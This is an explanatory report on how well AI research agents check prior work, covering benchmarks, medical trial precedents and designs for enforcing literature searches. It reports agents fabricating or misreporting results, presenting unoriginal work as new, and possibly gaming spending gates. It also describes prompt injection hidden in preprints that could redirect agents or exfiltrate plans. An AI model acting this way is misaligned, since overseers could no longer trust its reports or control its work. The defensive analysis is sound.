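Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, but each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best of them would typically score close to 60%. The top score alone is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 has any judgement of this kind. The effect of longer reasoning is better evidence, because it raised Fable 5's score by 12 points both in this test and in a harder version where the model scored one proposal at a time.

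When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to choose the more direct answer, against their instructions. This mistake accounts for part of the gap between models and people. Removing the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

The larger weakness is that nobody carried out the proposals. Each right answer is one researcher's opinion, and experts can be wrong about which ideas will work. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

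TASTE also involves no literature search, so a good score would not show that an agent can use the papers it finds. To test that, researchers could give the experts and the agent the same papers and ask which of two plans looks better in light of them. The initial 53% agreement suggests that they would need many experts or have to limit the test to easy cases.

### Agreement with later research

Later papers are the standard in the fullest test of this kind, which Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, built for AI research.

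One benchmark has 500 tasks in four fast-moving areas of AI, each requiring a decision as of a fixed date in late 2025. A task may involve predicting which research direction will gain momentum, identifying the most important bottleneck, ranking a team's options, or choosing a suitable conference for a project. Systems could read only papers from before the date, and the answers are based on later papers.

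Tian and colleagues ran four models alone, with a search tool that retrieved passages from the older papers, and inside three research-agent designs that used the same papers. The table shows scores from 0 to 1, averaged across the four models. The last column also averages across the three designs.

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with later research | 0.617 | 0.622 | 0.639 |
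| Accuracy of specific claims | 0.571 | 0.576 | 0.591 |
| Support from the older papers | – | 0.540 | 0.591 |
| Persuasiveness to a reviewer | 0.596 | 0.628 | 0.646 |

Agents supported their decisions better and made them more persuasive, but the decisions matched later research only slightly more often. Most of that gain came from one model, GLM-4.6, which rose from 0.586 to 0.640, while Gemini 3 rose only from 0.627 to 0.629. Across all the answers, persuasiveness had almost no correlation with matching later research (0.089), so the persuasiveness of an agent's plan gives reviewers very little evidence about whether later research will match it.

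Tian and colleagues call the underlying problem "evidence-decision decoupling", in which an agent cites relevant evidence but makes the wrong decision. In one planning task, an agent scored 0.892 for its use of evidence but 0.200 for its decision. It correctly found that tools for evaluating AI systems in physical environments were immature, so it ranked work on those tools last. The reference answer ranked that work first because the lack of mature tools was holding the field back.

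Agents also confused causes with symptoms, chose too broad or narrow a topic, recommended the wrong kind of action, or misjudged how soon an idea would be ready. The researchers then added checks between reading and deciding. In a bottleneck task, for example, the agent had to separate the failures it had read about from their causes before naming the bottleneck. The checks raised the match with later research by 0.028 and the accuracy of claims by 0.051. Both gains are larger than those from turning a plain model into an agent, although the researchers measured the two sets of gains on different sets of answers.

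The main score does a poor job of separating systems on half of the tasks. On questions about directions and bottlenecks, it measures how similar the answer's wording and meaning are to the reference, so any answer on roughly the right topic earns partial credit. Switching between the five systems changed a given model's average on either kind of question by at most 0.016. The planning tasks, which compare whole rankings, separate the systems better. On those tasks, GLM-4.6 scored 0.449 alone and between 0.565 and 0.646 as an agent, while Gemini 3 gained essentially nothing.

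Zhong and colleagues also compared agents' choices with later work, using proposals based on papers published through 2025. The agents reached about 26% of the human level at choosing the papers researchers later cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. They were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning those directions into the concrete methods people later tried.

A cruder approach is to measure how quickly papers gather citations. One team ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by their monthly citations over 15 months, then had models compare the papers' core ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. The best correlation with the citation ranking, 0.525, came from giving Gemini each paper's introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. The team had no human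 scores for comparison, so the models may have done poorly mainly because citations are a poor measure of an idea's quality.

Citation speed favours methods that are easy to reuse, and a famous laboratory can attract citations for reasons unrelated to quality. ForeSci's targets are richer, but both tests score an agent against what the field did next, which is not always what it should have done. An agent that spotted a valuable direction everyone else neglected would lose points on either test.

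Tests based on later research also go out of date quickly. Tian and colleagues had to use models whose training ended before 30 September 2025, since newer ones might have been trained on the answers. They searched 5,000 outputs from the two proprietary models for named papers and methods that appeared after the cutoff. They found no confirmed leaks, but the search could not rule out subtler kinds of hindsight.

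### Replaying real decisions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test built from its researchers' mistakes. The company looked through coding sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Models were shown only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

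Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, released about five months later, won 64%. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points.

The test favours the models because it includes only detours, moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of those. A model that wins 64% of comparisons at detours and 20% elsewhere will win more than half overall only if more than about two-thirds of all decisions are detours. The test is therefore better for comparing models with one another than with people.

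Another problem is that the record shows only what happened after the researcher's choice, so the judge's score for the model's choice rests on a guess. A suggestion that sounds sensible might have wasted more time than the researcher's choice did. The judge may also give higher scores to suggestions written in the style of other Claude models.

Even so, this design would suit prior-work checks well. Testers could pick moments just after an agent or a researcher had read a relevant paper, remove everything that came later, and ask the agent being tested what to do next. They would need to include good decisions as well as bad ones, so that an agent could not score well by always changing the plan.

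### Running every experiment

Kanke's study reduces the guesswork in judging an agent's choices by running the experiments it ranked last as well as those it ranked first. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each received seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model read the text and code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments. It set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of passing it and ranked the five. The models worked both alone and in teams, and proposed 415 experiments in total. Separate agents then ran nearly all of them.

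Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from what happened:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Pass rate for the other papers' experiments | 0.240 |
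| The agent that designed the experiment | 0.192 |
| Average forecast of six models that did not search | 0.179 |

Kanke also compared each agent with a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the written descriptions of the five experiments. The agents' reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage. Their Brier scores were better by 0.006, with a confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse.

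The agents' rankings were not clearly useful either. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment that the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But agents tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them, and picking the experiment written first worked about as well.

The searches may still have been useful. The agents searched before designing their experiments, so the written descriptions may already have contained the useful parts of what they read. The fresh copy would then have benefited from the same search. A fairer test would compare experiments designed with and without searching. Models also judged which experiments were valuable, and no people took part for comparison.

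### Shadow evaluations

The previous tests isolate single decisions, but a research project is a long series of them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whole projects with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked the original authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could search the web freely because the original paper's answer was not yet online.

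They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through changes to its weights. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate credits for graphics processors.

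| | Personality paper | Data-table paper |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the original paper | 52 | 69 |

The agents' literature reviews impressed the original authors, who also found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong after that. On the personality question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, although it had 110 hours left. Its tests were small and relied heavily on artificial data, so a negative result was weak evidence that an idea was bad.

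That agent then argued that no method of the kind it had been asked for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Nguyen also found that the detector the agent proposed instead was either identical to one earlier method or a reduced version of another. The agent wrote in its paper that it had used part of that second method, yet it still presented a very similar detector as a contribution.

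Counting citations would mislead here. The agents cited far fewer papers than the original authors, but the reviewer's main objections did not concern how much either agent had read, and the agent with more references received the lower score. Two papers are too few to establish a pattern, but adding references would not have fixed the weak experiments.

The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unused.

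Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-table project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. This agent found a real dataset, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, so the earlier agent's reluctance to spend money does not explain all the failures.

Two research questions are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The researchers also required the agents to write a paper, so an agent with no good result could not just report that. Some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. The team published the reviews, along with the agent's logs for the project whose original paper is now public, so that others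 can check their interpretation.

The shadow evaluation did not measure the effect of checking prior work, because every agent had access to the literature. Adding a group without access would be expensive, and results would vary so much between projects that researchers would need far more than two projects.

### Planting a paper

A more direct test would control what an agent can find. Testers would give matched copies of an agent the same task and the same collection of papers, except for one planted paper. This paper would be decisive for some copies, misleading for others, and irrelevant for the rest. Any systematic difference between the groups would come from that paper. Researchers used the same logic to expose the novelty check that kept rejecting copied proposals after they had removed the papers the proposals were copied from.

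Two existing tests come close to measuring research judgement. *DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 questions whose answers an agent can work out from two independent sets of records. In one version of each question, the researchers add a plausible document that states a wrong answer directly. Agents often found the true records but accepted the false document without checking it against them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a test with 5,933 misleading documents, which vary in style and in the authority of the institution named as their source. The test counts an agent as misled only if its final report endorses the false conclusion.

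Both tests ask for answers or reports, whereas a prior-work check has to improve a plan. A version for research agents could work like this:

1. Testers choose a task on which they have privately measured three methods. The obvious method scores 50, a better one scores 80 and a worse one scores 20.
2. Each copy of the agent writes a plan before searching, and the testers lock it.
3. The copy then searches a private collection. The decisive paper gives sound evidence for the better method. The misleading paper recommends the worse method on the basis of a single run against a poorly tuned baseline.
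4. The copy revises its plan and runs it.
5. The testers record whether it opened the planted paper, whether it changed its plan, and what score it achieved.

The misleading paper must contain a flaw that a careful reader could find. Otherwise, trusting the paper would be the right decision given what the agent could know, and the test would penalize good judgement.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the scoring. They compare a cautious agent with a trusting one, with 100 copies of each agent in each group.

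| Agent | Planted paper | Opened it | Changed plan | Chose better method | Chose worse method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Decisive | 60 | 45 | 40 | 5 | 60.5 |
| Cautious | Misleading | 60 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 44.0 |
| Cautious | Irrelevant | 60 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50.0 |
| Trusting | Decisive | 90 | 85 | 80 | 5 | 72.5 |
| Trusting | Misleading | 90 | 85 | 5 | 80 | 27.5 |
| Trusting | Irrelevant | 90 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50.0 |

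The trusting agent searches better and changes its plan more often, but bad papers change its plan as readily as good ones do. A decisive paper raises its average score by 22.5 points, and a misleading paper lowers it by the same amount. The cautious agent gains 10.5 points from a decisive paper and loses 6 from a misleading one.

Separate scores also show what to fix. The cautious agent's biggest problem is that 40 of its 100 copies never opened the decisive paper, so its developers should work on search. The trusting agent rarely misses the paper but needs to get better at weighing evidence. A single average across all three groups would be 51.5 for the cautious agent and 50 for the trusting one, which would hide both problems.

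With these numbers, the trusting agent does better overall if real searches find decisive papers more than about 1.4 times as often as misleading ones. Developers would therefore need to estimate how often each kind occurs in the agent's field before combining the scores.

Such a test need not cost much. If five copies of an agent in each of three groups attempted 20 tasks, the test would take 300 runs per agent. At $12 a run, roughly what a reproduction attempt cost in *RECLAIM*, that comes to $3,600. Having many tasks matters more than having many copies, because copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake on the same task.

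An agent might recognise a planted paper because nothing else cites it, and then behave more carefully than usual. Testers could reduce this risk by using real papers. They could hide a real decisive paper from some copies, and the misleading paper could be one whose result later failed to replicate. The agent's training data would have to end before either paper appeared, or the agent might remember the answer. Any invented papers should stay in the private collection, since people and other agents could mistake them for real research if they reached the open web.

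The planted-paper test works only for tasks where somebody already knows which method is best. It can measure how well an agent uses a paper relevant to its plan, but not whether the agent chose a question worth studying. To judge that, researchers still need experts to examine whole projects, as in the shadow evaluations.

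## How a requirement could be written and enforced

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. Clinical trials are expensive and can harm participants, so many researchers argue that nobody should start one without reviewing the earlier trials. Some funders and journals now require this. The results of those requirements are the best available guide to which rules change what researchers do and which ones a researcher can satisfy with a citation.

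### Evidence of waste in medicine

The standard example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. Researchers ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) combined the results in date order and recalculated the combined estimate after each trial. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the estimate showed a statistically significant reduction of about 26% in the odds of dying. The next 25 trials, with 34,542 patients, hardly changed it.

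*Redundant trials can be prevented* (Kim and Hasford, 2020) lists similar cases. In one, researchers ran 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery, between 1987 and 2002. By the twelfth trial, in 1992, the combined results had already established that the drug reduced the need for transfusions. Later reports typically cited only a fifth of the previous trials.

This neglect was not limited to one drug. Robinson and Goodman (2011) checked 1,523 trials in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* and found that the typical report cited 21% of the earlier trials on the same question. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many existed. Among trials with at least five predecessors, 46% cited one or none. Some researchers may have read trials they did not cite, which Robinson and Goodman could not check.

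In *Unknown knowns*, Cooper, Jones and Sutton contacted researchers whose trials covered the same ground as an existing systematic review published by the organisation Cochrane. A systematic review searches for all the studies on a question by a stated method and weighs them together. Of the 24 researchers who replied, 11 had known about the Cochrane review when they designed their trial, and eight said that a review of any kind had influenced the design.

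The two drug cases are less clear-cut than they look. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, reanalysed the streptokinase trials with a method that corrects for retesting the pooled result after each new trial. They found that the evidence became conclusive only in 1985, after two very large trials had started. The earlier trials also used different comparisons, including heparin, glucose and no treatment, and many had serious flaws. Boesen and Gluud conclude that the two large trials were justified. Those trials enrolled about 29,000 of the 34,542 patients in the supposedly redundant trials, so most of the apparent waste depends on whether they were justified. Boesen and Gluud work at the unit that developed the method, and they did not register their analysis plan in advance.

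Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, accepts that the later aprotinin trials were probably unnecessary for measuring blood loss, but not for measuring deaths. A large trial published in 2008 found about 50% more deaths with aprotinin than with the alternative drugs. David Henry, who had led the Cochrane review that Rosén criticised, replied that the updated review still found no increase in deaths compared with a placebo, though he agreed that small trials may have under-reported deaths.

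Rosén also found that the largest aprotinin "trial", with 1,784 patients, was not properly randomised, and its senior author later agreed that it fell short of modern standards. Critics had faulted researchers for not citing it. A rule that counted citations would have rewarded people for citing a flawed study.

A research agent could make the aprotinin mistake too. If several papers establish that a training method raises accuracy, an agent might drop a planned test of whether the same method makes a model more deceptive. Before an agent calls an experiment redundant, it should check that the earlier work measured the same outcome.

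Repeating earlier work is sometimes useful. Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014), in *Accumulating Research*, gathered many cases in which a review of existing trials would have settled a question sooner. They also found a few in which later trials challenged the early results. A requirement should therefore allow researchers to repeat earlier work if they justify doing so.

### The death at Johns Hopkins

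In June 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma experiment at Johns Hopkins University. The lead researcher, Alkis Togias, had cited four reports in which 20 people inhaled the drug without harm. University investigators later found reports of lung damage published between 1953 and 1962.

According to Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death*, the Baltimore Sun concluded that Togias had made "a good-faith effort" to research the risks but had used only a few sources. One was the medical database PubMed, which then went back only to 1966. Later papers had cited the older warnings, so following citations might have uncovered them.

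No search could have found some other evidence. Togias's main support for the drug's safety was a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco. According to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn't Report Outcomes*, the university disclosed after Roche's death that two volunteers in that study had become ill after inhaling the drug, one of them seriously, and that the researchers had not reported it. Togias also had a warning in his own data, because his first volunteer developed a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function. He put this down to a virus and continued the study, in which Roche was the third volunteer.

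A better search might not have saved the volunteer who died, since neither panel that reviewed her death thought the older reports would have stopped the trial. But Togias would have satisfied any rule that required only a search. If he had been required to state which databases he used and how far back they went, a reviewer could have noticed that everything before 1966 was missing. The first volunteer's symptoms were also a reason to search again, so a single check at the start is not enough for a dangerous experiment.

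The ethics committee was supposed to be the second safeguard. The federal Office for Human Research Protections inspected Johns Hopkins in July 2001 and found that the committee had not reviewed the study at a properly convened meeting. The office suspended the university's research on people on 19 July and reinstated its authorisation two days later, as *Focus of findings lost in media spotlight* (2001) reports.

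### What funders and journals now require

Britain's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) requires applicants to justify new research with existing evidence. *The use of systematic reviews in the planning, design and conduct* (Jones, Conroy and colleagues, 2013) covers the paperwork for 48 trials that the NIHR funded between 2006 and 2008. Applicants cited a systematic review for 37 of the trials and used one in the design of 20. The funding boards never commented on whether an application included a review or how the applicants had used it.

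Bhurke, Cook and colleagues (2015), in *Using systematic reviews to inform NIHR HTA trial planning and design*, went back to 47 of the same trials and reached a much happier result:

| | Jones and colleagues | Bhurke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials examined | 48 | 47 |
| Used a review in planning or design | 20 (42%) | 42 (89%) |
| Used it to justify the treatments compared | 6 | 38 |

Most of the gap comes from the last row. Bhurke and colleagues, several of whom worked for the NIHR's coordinating centre, were much more willing to count a review as justifying the comparison. They also found that all 34 trials funded in 2013 cited a review, but only five used one to choose what to measure, and only two to decide how long to follow patients. Applicants clearly learned to cite reviews, but it is much less clear whether the reviews changed many trials. Both studies covered only funded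 trials, so they cannot show whether the requirement stopped any bad ones.

According to Bhurke and colleagues, NIHR staff supplement what applicants write with their own updated search before the board decides, so that the board does not miss recent research.

Since 2005, The Lancet has asked clinical trial researchers to summarise the earlier evidence and explain what their results add. Its papers now include a panel describing what the researchers searched for and where. In *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect of such rules in 4,003 trials that each had at least one Cochrane review available to cite. The share that cited a systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% in 2020–2021.

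The journals' rules do not seem to explain the increase. In journals that explicitly required a citation, 61% of trials had one, compared with 56% in journals with no requirement. The difference was not significant after Jia and colleagues adjusted for other factors, and they suggest that journals may not enforce their rules. Only 142 of the trials appeared in journals with an explicit requirement, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

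Another weakness of enforcement by journals is that a paper reaches them after the researchers have spent the money and treated the patients. By then, the researchers can add a citation in a minute. A funder can ask for the evidence while the plan can still change. For agents, the nearest equivalent to the funder is whoever controls the computing budget.

Having a good review available is not enough. Kim and Hasford describe a review from 2000 on preventing pain from injections of the anaesthetic propofol. It set out what was still worth studying, but only 36% of the 136 trials that followed were clinically relevant by its standards, and the number of trials per year did not fall. Kim and Hasford also cite a survey in which 62 of 84 researchers thought people should use earlier results to decide whether a trial is needed, but only 42 had done so. The main obstacle was lack of time, followed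 by the belief that their trial was the first of its kind. Agents have plenty of time to read, but they can just as easily believe that their work is the first of its kind.

### What agents are told to do today

Orchestra Research's *autoresearch*, a public set of instructions for coding agents that shares its name with Karpathy's loop, covers a project from the first question to the finished paper. It tells the agent to search several sources before its first experiment, save a summary of every paper it finds and keep the search short. It also tells the agent to return to the literature whenever it gets stuck or gets an unexpected result.

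This is sensible advice, but the step that the instructions label "MANDATORY" is setting a timer that prompts the agent every 20 minutes so that it never stops working. Nothing would prevent an agent from starting its experiments with an empty literature folder. The instructions' one "hard rule" about order requires the agent to save its plan for an experiment to the project's version history before it saves any results. Adding the search to that rule would take one more sentence.

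Laboratories' published projects vary in how they treat prior work. Anthropic's project on fixing alignment failures began with a literature survey, while its weak-to-strong project did not require one. Each decision applied to only one project, so neither amounts to a general policy.

### Four ways to write the rule

A requirement for agents could take at least four forms:

| Rule | What it catches | What it costs | How it becomes a formality |
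|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Searches the agent would otherwise have forgotten | Almost nothing | The agent ignores it or runs one vague query |
| A gate that blocks spending until a search record exists | Projects that start with no search | One search per project, and a delay | The agent fills in the form with plausible text |
| A threshold by cost or risk | Expensive or dangerous projects | Somebody has to estimate both | The agent splits the work into small runs or rates it as safe |
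| An independent reviewer of the record | Missing sources, misread papers and invented searches | A second model's time, or a person's | The reviewer approves anything that looks complete |

An instruction in the prompt is enough for five-minute experiments, where missing a paper wastes little time, but it is a weak safeguard for anything larger. The agents in ResearchGym rarely searched the literature even when strongly encouraged to, and one agent in the shadow evaluations stopped exploring after five of the 42 hours it had planned.

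A gate is much harder to ignore because the scaffold withholds the computing budget until the record exists. Software can confirm that every cited paper is real and that the searches came before the first run, but not that the agent understood what it read. A gate could therefore easily produce the same empty compliance as Li and Zhao's forced reading.

Agents may also fill in the record falsely. In the ResearchArena project, Zhang and colleagues compared the numbers in agents' papers with the output files from the agents' experiments and found mismatches in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. An agent that misreports its experiments could also misreport its searches. The scaffold should therefore copy the queries and the list of opened pages directly from its logs, and leave the agent to write only the interpretation.

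A spending threshold must apply to the whole project. Otherwise an agent could avoid a $100 threshold on a $3,000 project by running it as 60 experiments at $50 each. The requirement also needs triggers based on risk, since an experiment on a handful of volunteers might be risky but fall below any sensible spending threshold. For agents, these triggers could include acting outside a sealed test environment, using a held-out test set, training a model to misbehave, and producing a result that will inform a decision to release a model.

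Of the four, only the reviewer can reduce the chance that a search misleads the agent. The other three lead to more searching, which helps only if the agent uses what it finds well. But a reviewer needs to see more than the finished record. ResearchArena used one AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on human-written papers from a leading conference, it scored the accepted papers 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones on a ten-point scale, while human reviewers had separated them by 1.52 points.

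Other AI reviewers in the project could inspect the code and logs as well as the manuscript, and they scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower than the manuscript-only reviewer had. People who inspected the files also found fabricated results and experiments that did not match their plans, which suggests that the lower scores were more accurate. The AI reviewers had read-only access to the files and looked up references in three databases. Someone reviewing a search record should have the same access to the agent's logs and should also run a few searches of their own, as the NIHR's staff do, preferably with a different model or index.

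The expense is easy to justify for large projects. A $10 review of a $3,000 project pays for itself if it prevents one wasted project in every 300 reviewed, and a $100 review by a person pays for itself if it prevents one in 30. A $10 review makes no sense for a 33-cent training run, because it costs about 30 times as much as the run.

Reviewers can drift into approving everything, as the NIHR's silent funding boards and the committee at Johns Hopkins suggest. Developers could test for this by occasionally deleting the most important paper from a record before the reviewer sees it, then tracking how often the reviewer still approves.

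The rules can also be combined. A developer could put an instruction in every prompt, add a gate that applies above a spending limit, and send only the most expensive or dangerous projects to a reviewer.

### A usable search record

The agent's record of its search should be short enough to read and specific enough to dispute. It should begin with the agent's plan before the search, so that readers can tell what changed. It should then list the questions the agent asked, the sources it searched, the closest items it found, what it changed and why, and what would reverse the decision.

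The example below is for a small safety experiment. The plan and search are invented, but the Google DeepMind post is real and is the one on sparse autoencoders described earlier. Its simpler method was a linear probe, a basic classifier trained directly on a model's internal activity.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan before the search | Build a monitor from sparse autoencoders that flags harmful requests to a small open model. Budget: $400. Success means missing fewer harmful requests than a keyword filter, with no more false alarms. |
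| Questions | Has anyone compared this kind of monitor with simpler ones? What is the strongest baseline? Has the idea already failed? |
| Sources searched | arXiv, Semantic Scholar, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, three laboratories' blogs and the team's own experiment log, all on 1 December 2026. One blog blocked the agent. |
| Closest items found | Google DeepMind's post of March 2025, read in full: sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. One team, different model. Also two related papers, abstracts only. |
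| What changed and why | The baseline is now a linear probe, because beating a keyword filter would prove little. A $40 pilot of five runs comes before the full experiment. |
| What would reverse the decision | Return to the full plan if the new monitor beats the probe in all five pilot runs. Search again if the probe does much worse than the post suggests it should. |

Despite one team's negative result, the agent kept its idea, but it adopted a harder baseline and added a cheap test. The test will save $360 if the negative result also holds for the agent's model. The agent will go ahead only if the new monitor wins all five runs, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the two monitors were equally good.

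A reviewer could also see at once from the record that the agent never read one of the blogs and read only the abstracts of the two related papers. A record containing only "searched the literature, found relevant work, updated the baseline" would have passed a lax gate but given the reviewer nothing to check.

An agent is most likely to be vague in the last field, writing something like "new evidence". The entry should be a specific result the agent could observe. The agent will then also know when to reopen the search, as Togias had reason to do after his first volunteer fell ill.

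### Side effects of open search

A rule that sends agents onto the open web more often also exposes them to more dangers, including hidden instructions. A web page or paper can contain instructions that a person would never notice, for example in white letters on a white background, and a language model may follow them as if they came from its user. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden prompts in 17 preprints on arXiv, including orders to give only positive reviews. Someone could just as well hide instructions for research agents to cite a paper, adopt its method or run a piece of code.

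Developers can limit the damage a malicious page can do by splitting the work between two agents. One searches and returns notes in a fixed format, and the other plans the experiment from those notes without seeing the raw pages. The searching agent should have no access to passwords, private code or the computing budget. Pages could still contain false claims, and the notes could still pass on bad advice, but this split makes it much harder for someone to take control of the experiment through a page. However, because the searching agent can't see the private code, it may miss a paper whose relevance is clear only to someone who knows that code.

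A prior-work check can also expose an agent to leaked answers, which matters most when the experiment is itself a test. Suppose an agent is measuring how well a model solves a set of security puzzles, and somebody has posted the solutions online. If the agent reads them during its check and works a hint into the prompt, even unintentionally, the model's score will be too high. The remedy is to finish the search before the test begins, block pages that contain the test's questions, and keep a list of everything the agent opened so that people can look for leaks afterwards. Blocking pages also hides legitimate prior work about the test, such as a report that some of its answers are wrong, so a person or a separate agent should look for such work.

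Searching can also reveal the agent's plans. A query such as "sparse autoencoder monitor for harmful requests" shows the search company what the team is working on, and a series of queries can reveal most of a project. For safety research, the harm can go beyond losing a lead over competitors, because a query might describe a way around a model's safeguards that nobody has blocked yet.

A team can avoid some of this by searching its own copy of a public index, which works for arXiv but not for most of the web. It can also send broader queries to outside services and sort the results privately, although it will probably find less that way. The search record is confidential until the team publishes its results, because it describes the plan more clearly than any single query does.

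These dangers compound one another. An agent could follow a hidden instruction to put its confidential plan into the address of the next page it visits, where the page's owner could read it. An agent that holds private information should therefore be limited in which addresses it can visit, whatever the search rule requires.

### The case for and against a mandate

The published arguments about a mandate come mostly from medicine. Karen Robinson, who co-wrote the study of how few earlier trials researchers cite, says in *Researchers ignore past studies when conducting new ones* that "investigators should be required to do a systematic review" and that ethics boards must be able to judge whether they have done one. Kim and Hasford think European law already allows this. On their reading, applicants should have to show that a real uncertainty remains and explain how earlier research shaped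 the new trial. Ethics committees should enforce this, but Kim and Hasford warn that the committees will need enough staff.

Boesen and Gluud's work points to a difficulty with any such rule. The higher the standard of evidence, the fewer earlier trials meet it, so a determined researcher "can probably always find reasons to conduct a new trial". A language model can produce such reasons even more easily. But if the standard is too low, people will abandon questions that flawed studies only appear to have settled. No wording removes this trade-off, so somebody has to read the record and judge it.

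Agent developers have expressed their views more through their designs than by arguing about mandates. Anthropic's two projects offer weak evidence on each side. A fixed workflow held back the agents in the weak-to-strong project, but the agents in the other project did worse without their literature survey.

Much of the medical argument also depends on the involvement of patients. Giving people a placebo when the evidence already favours the treatment is wrong even if the trial costs nothing. An unnecessary training run wastes electricity and machine time, so for most agent experiments the case for a mandate depends on how much money it would save, and the cheapest experiments would save too little to justify one. The ethical argument still applies to experiments that could harm people or systems outside the project, however little they cost.

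Developers of agents can also test whether a rule works, which medicine has struggled to do. Jia and colleagues could only compare journals that had chosen different rules. A laboratory that runs hundreds of agent projects could randomly assign half of them a gate, then count how many in each half unknowingly repeated earlier work. Suppose relevant prior work exists for 20% of projects and a search finds it 60% of the time. If agents acted on everything their searches found, the gate would cut unknowing repeats from 20% to 8%, and about 130 projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If repeats were as common with the gate as without it, the laboratory would know that its agents were only filling in the form.
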